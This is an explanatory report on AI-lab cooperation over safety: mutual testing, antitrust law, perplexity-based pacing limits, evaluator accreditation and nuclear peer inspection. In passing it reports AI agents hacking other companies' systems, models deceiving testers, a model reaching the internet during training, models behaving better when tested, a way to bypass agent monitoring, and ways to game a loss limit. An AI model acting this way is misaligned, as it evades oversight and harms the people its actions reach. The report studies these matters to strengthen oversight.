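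In their reports, Anthropic's researchers judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as their own models, and OpenAI gave Claude the top marks in one group of tests. But the labs didn't compare the models on equal terms. For one test, OpenAI reused prompts that its staff had developed by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude a good chance of doing well. Anthropic couldn't test o3-pro because its tools didn't work with that model, and it couldn't run any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. The exercise also came too late to stop a bad release, because all the models were already on sale. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before either report came out.

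### The draft contract of 2026

The Information reported on 21 September that the two companies and their lawyers had worked on a legally binding version early in 2026. Under the main terms, according to Mint, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and keep none of the other's data.

It isn't clear whether the negotiations between OpenAI and Anthropic led to a deal. The South Korean broadcaster SBS cites a source who didn't know whether the companies had concluded one before July, when OpenAI's agents spent four days hacking OpenAI's own systems and those of other companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. SBS describes the negotiations as past, while *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes them as still under way in September.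 Neither company appears to have announced a signed contract since.

A signed contract would not have covered the agents behind the July attack, because OpenAI hadn't released them. On 15 September, Elon Musk proposed that labs test each other's models before release. This would be much more useful for safety, but it would also give a competitor a look at an unreleased product.

### Secrets, copying and publicity

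Labs often most want to hide the information that testers most need. A model's private reasoning can help show whether it deceived a user on purpose or made a mistake, but it can also help a rival train a model to reason the same way. Even a single number can be sensitive. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs typically treat figures on how well their training is going as closely guarded trade secrets.

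Test access can also help a rival copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A tester sends a model thousands of difficult prompts, with some filters off, and records the answers, much as someone trying to copy the model would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. That estimate includes other ways of following a leader besides distillation, but it suggests how much of its lead a lab could lose.

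The no-retention clause would presumably reduce this risk, but a lab can't easily check whether a rival has deleted everything. The clause also makes the tests less useful, since a tester who finds a serious fault needs the transcripts to prove it.

Labs were already wary of each other in 2025. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer, after the two labs had tested each other's models but before they published their reports. Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. A contract can allow safety tests and forbid competitive use, but the two are harder to separate in practice, because a prompt that tests a model's hacking skill also shows a competitor how good the model is at coding.

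Publicity is another problem. Mint summarises the 2025 results by saying that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers about breaking rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful requests. Either company could quote the finding about its rival to sell its own models. The labs might also be lenient with each other, since each knows that the other is writing a report too. In 2025 they exchanged results before publishing, to avoid misunderstandings. This was sensible, and there is no sign that they softened anything, but it would also have given them a chance to bargain over what to leave out. Anthropic is now a public company, so a harsh report by a rival could also move its share price.

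### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal regardless of their benefits, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. For most others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Offenders can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

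Joint safety standards usually fall into the second group. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, steel producers had packed a meeting to vote down plastic electrical conduit. The Court recognised that private standards can help competition if fair procedures keep members from rigging them. A rule that every lab must test its models for hacking skills and report the results in the same way would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, because labs could still compete on how quickly they improve their models.

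A joint slowdown is much riskier legally because it limits competition directly. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. Under that ruling, competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe, which is roughly the argument for pacing AI. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. The carmakers' alleged purpose was worse than the labs' would be, but the case shows that an agreement to hold back a technology can draw an antitrust suit even if nobody fixes a price.

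Some rules are hard to classify. The seven-week testing rule in the earlier example would delay every lab's releases, but the delay would be a by-product of the testing. A court would probably ask whether the tests needed seven weeks.

The law covers agreements, so a lab can still slow down by itself. Competitors can also generally lobby together for a law that would bind them all. But encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement legal, as the Supreme Court ruled in a 1940 case against oil companies. Although the White House accord invites the companies to set standards together, it can't exempt them from the Sherman Act.

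In September, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Fladgate reports that Ferguson warned of "moat digging" to keep competitors out, which is similar to Aidan Gomez's concern about a cartel. This concern is a better argument for limiting what a waiver covers than for refusing one. The labs could instead ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular agreement, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing.

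After Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, four paying subscribers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to a slowdown that would restrict improvements to the products subscribers pay for. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) dates the suit to 18 September, while SBS dates it to 20 September. No court appears to have ruled on it by early December.

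The suit looks fairly weak. Four chief executives can publicly support the same essay without having agreed to do anything. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic also released models cheaper than their predecessors, which makes the alleged harm harder to show. But even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because any later meeting about the pace of development could become evidence.

### A common limit based on perplexity

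Even if the law allowed the labs to agree on a limit, they would still need a way to measure how close each of them was to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wanted developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and also named perplexity as a candidate measure.

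Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Take the sentence "The cat sat down", and suppose a model gives its four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplied together, these make 0.01. The log-perplexity is ln(100)/4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is 3.16. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between about three equally likely words.

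Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and he expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. With natural logarithms, going from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki argues that small improvements in prediction like this can bring abilities that nobody foresaw. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thinks AI could help produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring will keep up.

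Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

#### Is it easy to game?

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan argues that a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. The arithmetic supports this. If the model in the example gave "down" a probability of one in a million instead of 0.1, its perplexity would rise from 3.16 to about 56, even though it predicted the other three words just as well.

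The same trick works on a long text. Suppose a lab has a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76. The lab picks tokens that make up 1% of the test text and trains the model to rate them a million times less likely than it should. This adds 13.8/100, or about 0.14, to the log-perplexity, bringing it to 0.90, roughly the same as GPT-4's. The lab can reverse the change whenever it wants to use the model.

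An auditor with access to the training code would probably notice something so crude. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the even cruder example of a model that would have infinite perplexity because it never writes the letter Z. They suggest that auditors could read a lab's code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the lab had hidden. They worry more about choices a lab might make for honest reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Kaplan's objection is therefore very strong against a limit that labs police themselves and weaker against one that competent auditors check. Pachocki didn't say who would do the checking.

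Even honest labs' scores are hard to compare, because labs divide text into tokens differently. If another model gave the same sentence the same total probability of 0.01 but read it as two tokens, its perplexity would be 10 instead of 3.16. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested measuring bits per byte, which would remove this difference. The sentence is 16 bytes long, so both models would score log₂(100)/16, or about 0.42.

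Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. It uses the same tokens as OpenAI, and with OpenAI's permission it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a test set made from one company's code favours labs that train heavily on similar code. A neutral party would have to write the test for a common limit and keep it secret.

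#### How much does it miss?

After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compares OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers.

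| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. At Anthropic, three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss also differed in ability, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. Loss is therefore poorly suited to a safety limit, which needs to set a maximum.

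This is a good argument against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki wanted to combine it with other measurements. Mint's *Explained* quotes his warning that reasoning before answering makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. The models in the table are also old. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress came from elsewhere. Since GPT-5.3, its pretraining loss has fallen quickly, so perplexity may be more informative now than it was in 2024. The breakthroughs in mathematics fit this view but don't prove it, because other parts of training were improving at the same time.

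Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. Its automated tests also find less misaligned behaviour in its larger models: scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan admits that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the better scores may partly reflect models behaving better in tests than they otherwise would.

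A limit could also become harder to keep the longer it lasted. Larsen and colleagues point out that labs would continue to discover better training methods without using them, and a lab that broke the limit could then catch up very quickly. The gain from cheating, *g* in the earlier condition for obedience, would grow every month. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and would prefer one that also restricted work on new training methods.

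Kaplan would track capability after all training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual dangers, but a lab could game them too, for example by testing a model without its best tools. Checking them would also require much more access than checking a loss figure, so Kaplan wants outside auditors inside the labs. A lab that won't let a rival see its private reasoning text might let an auditor see it, though probably not if the auditor's reports went to the rival.

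### Delaying alone and delaying together

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic could set the length of the delay and extend it without anyone's consent. OpenAI had also acted alone in September, when it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after a fault in the network filters let a model connect to the internet during training, according to Infobae. It later acknowledged that the pause had made it less competitive.

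Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because lying in a prospectus is legally risky, but points out that the company kept releasing products on schedule.

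A company that delays alone doesn't have to prove anything to its rivals, but in a joint delay each lab would want proof that the others had stopped, and all of them would have to agree on what "stopped" meant. If the rule covered only pretraining, a lab could spend the six weeks on reinforcement learning. The effect on each lab would also depend on timing, since a lab that had just finished a big training run might lose almost nothing from a ban on starting another, while one about to start would lose the full six weeks. The labs would also have to agree on when to resume, which is hard when they disagree about which measure shows that resuming is safe.

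A joint delay is attractive because no participant falls behind another. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that is three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead if it waited six weeks alone. If all the American labs wait together, Chinese labs still gain on them. Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead, which ChinaTalk estimates at six to seven months, assuming that the Chinese labs keep up their pace. They might not, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

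Amodei accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without falling behind. That leaves room for a six-week delay, but people disagree about how much of the lead democracies can safely give up. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. If they always want a bigger lead before slowing down, they will never slow down.

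Legislation would remove some of these obstacles. Amodei wants Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Labs would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other, so they would have much less to fear from antitrust suits, and no lab could refuse to take part. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, with an exemption for safety research. The company decides what counts as safety research, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether its researchers had used the new model for anything else.

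## How can independent evaluators be held to one standard without a single owner?

Independent evaluators can examine systems that an AI lab would never show a rival, but other people can rely on their findings only if a pass from one evaluator means roughly the same as a pass from another. Laboratories that test drinking water or car parts achieve this consistency while remaining separate businesses. National bodies accredit the laboratories and inspect one another, and the laboratories regularly measure identical samples to find out which of them are getting wrong answers. AI evaluation has very little of this so far, and in most cases the AI lab still chooses who evaluates it.

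### Lenient evaluators and shared blind spots

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers a rule under which every AI system needs approval from an accredited evaluator, but labs may choose which one. An evaluator with low standards wins the most customers, because it gives labs less trouble and its certificate is worth just as much. Low standards then reinforce themselves, because an evaluator that rarely finds anything sees little point in improving its methods, and its staff get used to models passing, which makes it harder for any of them to object.

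Something similar happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts that banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk.

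Labs want to keep choosing when and how deeply outsiders assess them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This discretion is reasonable for a lab that wants to find faults, but it also allows a lab to avoid finding them.

Making every evaluator run the same tests could stop labs from shopping around for a lenient one, but it also makes evaluators more likely to miss the same faults. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a particular fault. If they work independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they all use one test that has a 30% chance of being unable to detect the fault, they all miss it 30% of the time, and the lab can still advertise three clean reports.

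Even good tests can miss serious problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", which was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated alignment tests hadn't detected severe misalignment in it.

Evaluators can also share a blind spot even when they use different tests. Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning that evaluators and lab staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about which risks matter, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". A common standard therefore needs to be strict about competence and honesty but leave evaluators free to use different methods.

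### How testing laboratories do it

The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, comes close to this. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, train its staff, show that its methods suit their purpose and state how uncertain its results are. It doesn't prescribe one method for every test.

A laboratory that wants accreditation applies to an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or NATA in Australia. Assessors visit, watch the staff at work and go through the records. If they are satisfied, the body accredits the laboratory for specific tests, so accreditation for detecting lead in water does not cover detecting pesticides. After accreditation, the assessors keep coming back to check the laboratory's work.

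Experts from other accreditation bodies then inspect the accreditation body itself, usually at least every four years. Bodies that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, in which each promises to treat the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. UKAS sums up this principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Regional groups organise much of this work. *International recognition*, from IAAC, the group for the Americas, explains that a regional group also needs recognition from the global body before its members can benefit.

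Until recently, accreditation had two global bodies, ILAC for laboratories and IAF mainly for organisations that certify companies and products. According to ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, both set up their recognition arrangements in 2000, voted to merge in 2019 and established a joint nonprofit in 2024. The new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over all their functions on 1 January 2026, according to NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026). National bodies stayed independent but had to join. Singapore's, SAC, applied so that other countries would keep recognising its accreditations. The merger took a little over six years, even though the two global bodies already worked closely together.

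Each level can exclude only the level directly below it. An accreditation body can suspend a laboratory, entirely or for a single test. The other signatories, acting through the arrangement's governing committee, can suspend an accreditation body, and the global body can withdraw recognition from a regional group. The global body can't suspend a laboratory in Leeds, but it can press UKAS to do so. The arrangement binds accreditation bodies but not governments, so a foreign regulator may still refuse a test result.

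Customers still choose and pay the laboratory, so an accredited laboratory still has an incentive to be lenient, but it risks losing its accreditation if it is. Laboratories might also look for a lenient accreditation body. EU law largely prevents this by allowing only one per country. In the US, several compete, so keeping them strict depends on inspections by other accreditation bodies.

### Proficiency testing

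An inspection can show that a laboratory follows good procedures, but the laboratory may still get wrong answers. Proficiency testing checks the answers. An organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same material, or passes one object between them, and compares their results with a reference value that they don't know. A common score is

*E*ₙ = (*x* − *X*)/√(*U*² + *V*²)

where *x* is the laboratory's result and *U* its uncertainty, and *X* and *V* are the reference value and its uncertainty. Each uncertainty is normally a range wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. The laboratory fails if *E*ₙ is above 1 or below −1, because the gap is then too big for the stated uncertainties to explain.

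Suppose an organiser gives AI evaluators the same model and the same set of hacking tasks. The reference success rate is 0.40 ± 0.04, and one evaluator reports 0.52 ± 0.05. The gap is 0.12, and the combined uncertainty is √(0.05² + 0.04²), or about 0.064. *E*ₙ is therefore about 1.9, and the evaluator fails.

An uncertainty of ±0.05 is about what 400 independent attempts would give. If the evaluator had made only 70 attempts and got the same 0.52, its uncertainty would have been about ±0.12 and its *E*ₙ about 0.95, so it would have passed. Organisers therefore also need to limit how uncertain a result may be.

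Evaluators might also take more care when they know they are being tested. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests among an evaluator's routine work where possible, an idea they take from forensic science. They also want an accredited body to run the tests under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisers of proficiency tests.

#### Why AI models are harder to measure

A national measurement institute can weigh a piece of metal more accurately than an ordinary laboratory, so it has a good claim to know the right answer. No organization has similar authority on a model's success rate at hacking. The 0.40 in the example is what one team measured using its own prompts and tools. If the other evaluator reached 0.52 by writing better prompts, it failed the test because it learned more about how dangerous the model is.

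Both figures could be right. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government paper, points out that some evaluations represent a typical user and others a skilled or malicious one. The organiser could remove this ambiguity by prescribing the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. The exercise would then show whether evaluators can follow a prescribed method. That is worth knowing, because the government network's joint tests showed that small differences in method could change the results. But it wouldn't show whether evaluators can discover something the prescribed method misses.

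Some organisers of proficiency tests use the participants' average as the reference. This would be risky for AI evaluation, because if nine evaluators overlook a fault and the tenth finds it, the tenth's result is the furthest from the average.

Models also change. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, notes in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a system that passed last month may behave differently today, and that the same input can produce different outputs by chance. An organiser can address both problems by keeping a frozen copy of the model and running it many times. The problem is harder for people who use the results, because the lab may have replaced the model by the time the report comes out.

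Models that recognise tests are also hard to evaluate. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the share of cases where OpenAI's o3 voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, two evaluators can agree perfectly and both be wrong about how it behaves in use. A well-known proficiency test would be especially vulnerable, because descriptions of it could end up in training data.

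One promising answer is for an organiser to train a model to have a hidden flaw and see which evaluators find it. Because the organiser knows what the flaw is, it can check their answers. Anthropic tried this with its own researchers in 2025. Three of four teams worked out the model's hidden objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Four teams are too few to tell whether skill or access explains the result, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. But this kind of test would reward an evaluator for finding what others missed.

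### The 2023 consortium and AEF-1

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted an international consortium of labs and evaluators to choose who evaluates each model, instead of each lab choosing its own evaluator. The consortium would certify evaluators for particular kinds of risk and assign them work on each new frontier model according to their strengths. Several organisations would examine the same model, and each would recommend approving or rejecting it. A lab therefore couldn't pick a lenient evaluator, and no single evaluator's blind spot would decide the result.

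The consortium would also set the fees for each kind of evaluation, so that evaluators didn't all crowd into one popular subject. The proposal calls this "price fixing" and says it might need an exception to US antitrust law. It also suggests hiding the evaluators' identities from the labs, but says this probably wouldn't work in such a small field. Another idea is to limit the number of certificates so that evaluators compete to be rigorous. That could easily backfire, because the first organisations to get certificates might keep out newcomers with different ideas.

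The proposal left open the hardest questions about membership and money. Labs might join without a say over standards, and funding might come from labs, governments or both. Nobody appears to have set up such a consortium, and labs have little reason to volunteer for one that would choose their evaluators.

Independent evaluators have since written their own common standard. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum working terms for them, such as access and independence. Kalkar and colleagues commend its rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family directly hold shares. In 2026 the Forum added conditions for evaluators who work inside labs. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, these evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the lab and payments that depend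 on the result.

A standard like this helps evaluators bargain with labs. If all twelve members of the Forum refuse to work without editorial control, a lab can't avoid that demand by hiring a different member, though it can hire a firm outside the Forum. But an evaluator could meet every condition in the standard and still produce wrong results. The government network's best-practice document covers how to run the tests, but nobody accredits evaluators against that either.

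Accreditation bodies have started to take an interest in AI. IAF (2025) announced that it had joined the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium, which UKAS and a trade association of testing companies formed. ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for organisations that certify how companies manage AI, but such a certificate concerns a company's procedures and doesn't show that anyone has tested a model well. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet.

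### Licensed verification organisations

American legislators have proposed to fill this gap by licensing evaluators. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to license "independent verification organizations". Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee.

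An applicant would submit a plan setting out its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary would license the applicant after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Different verifiers could therefore use different methods. Fathom supports the bill largely for this reason, arguing that competing verifiers will improve faster than a single test written into law.

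The largest labs, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire a licensed verifier and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the lab could not negotiate the wording first. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

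But the lab would choose its verifier and presumably pay it, as it does now. The bill relies on the fear of losing a licence to keep verifiers strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a proper fix that the lab failed to make. This gives a verifier a good reason to report every weakness it finds.

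The threat of losing a licence will keep verifiers strict only if the government catches lenient ones often enough. Suppose a verifier has a licence worth $100 million, and a strict report would give it a 50% chance of losing a $20 million contract. Strictness then has an expected cost of $10 million, so it pays only if leniency carries more than a 10% chance of losing the licence. Catastrophes are too rare to expose many bad reports, so the government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, and this power may matter more than the grounds for revocation. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because verifiers would be immune from nearly all of them.

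The bill's standard is also very loose. A lab must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a lab has done so. Licensing would determine who may make that judgement, but it would not make different verifiers' judgements comparable.

The states have moved faster, but each has adopted only part of a system. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws enacted in 2026. Illinois will require the largest labs to have an annual audit from 2028 but doesn't license the auditors. California will designate qualified verification organisations but doesn't require anyone to use them. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it.

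#### Taking the choice of evaluator away from the lab

Kalkar and colleagues propose going further than any of these laws. Companies would have to pay fees into a fund, and an administrator independent of both labs and evaluators would choose and pay the evaluator. A separate body would decide who qualified and would re-examine some finished evaluations, including a random sample. Its penalties would depend on the seriousness of the failure. An evaluator would get a deadline to correct a minor error and would have to pay for reanalysis of an unsupported conclusion. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its qualified status.

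Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary version in which the labs would pool money and the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund. It could begin without a law, but a lab could stop paying after a report it disliked. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, also relies on voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take that money back, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

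### Evaluators inside the labs

Licensing and accreditation would make evaluators more trustworthy, but evaluators would still need access to the parts of a lab's work where problems arise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually in the lab's offices, and can examine how the lab trains, monitors and restricts its models.

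METR, a nonprofit evaluator, ran the first trial at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring, and that a bug had left some agents' helpers unmonitored. Someone testing the model from outside would have had little chance of finding either problem.

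That summer METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. The visit grew from two days to six, and the evaluators spent about $400,000 in computing credits on AI analysis of the records, but they still couldn't question the model involved. Even a well-qualified evaluator can reach a weak conclusion if the lab limits its access, so evaluators need to state those limits in their reports.

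Both labs have since promised more. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic can ask METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

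Anthropic also hired Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and that some evaluators have objected in an open letter to giving this role to any firm that does other major business with the lab. Accenture's evaluators may well be honest, but a harsh report could cost their employer much more than the evaluation contract.

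OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks all four are good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor.

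| Arrangement | Who admits the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited testing laboratories | An accreditation body | The laboratory's customers | The accreditation body |
| Consortium proposed in 2023 | The consortium | Undecided | Presumably the consortium |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators adopt it themselves | No common arrangement | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | The Under Secretary licenses it, and a lab hires it | Presumably the lab | The Under Secretary can revoke its licence |
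| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Refusing a lab's money makes METR more independent than Accenture, though METR acknowledges that labs have given it access and computing credits. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports, but apparently not the right to end the arrangement. Ending it after a critical report would be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection as long as the public is paying attention.

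Long stays at a lab cause problems too, because evaluators may grow friendly with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff and making evaluators wait before they take a job at a lab they assessed or at one of its competitors. They admit that rotation needs more qualified people than the field may have. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can apply the same standards to both labs, which should make them easier to compare, but anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

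## How did nuclear and chemical companies police one another?

American nuclear companies send experts into each other's plants, grade what they find and show the grades to every chief executive in the industry. Chemical companies tried a gentler system in which each firm reported on itself, but the firms that joined don't seem to have cut pollution any faster than those that didn't. Incentives probably explain more of the difference than goodwill does. An insurer and a regulator backed the nuclear inspections, and nuclear companies had little to gain from another company's disgrace.

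### How INPO inspects and grades

In March 1979 part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, with a board made up mainly of their own chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book on INPO, describes how each company had kept to itself until then. The companies learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute, up to a limit, if an accident at any plant exhausts that plant's own insurance.

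The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. About a third of each 20-person team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. Each team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. The team also watched the plant's operators work through simulator exercises. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim only to complete them.

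INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of all the guests, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1. About 40% of grades were 1s, 40% to 50% were 2s, and most of the rest were 3s or 4s. INPO hadn't given a 5 since the late 1980s.

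The public never sees the grades, and INPO removes a plant's name before it shares lessons with other companies. This secrecy makes staff more willing to talk, but outsiders can't check whether the grades are fair.

Good inspectors are expensive. INPO matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually can't do. Members pay according to how many reactors they own, and the 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors.

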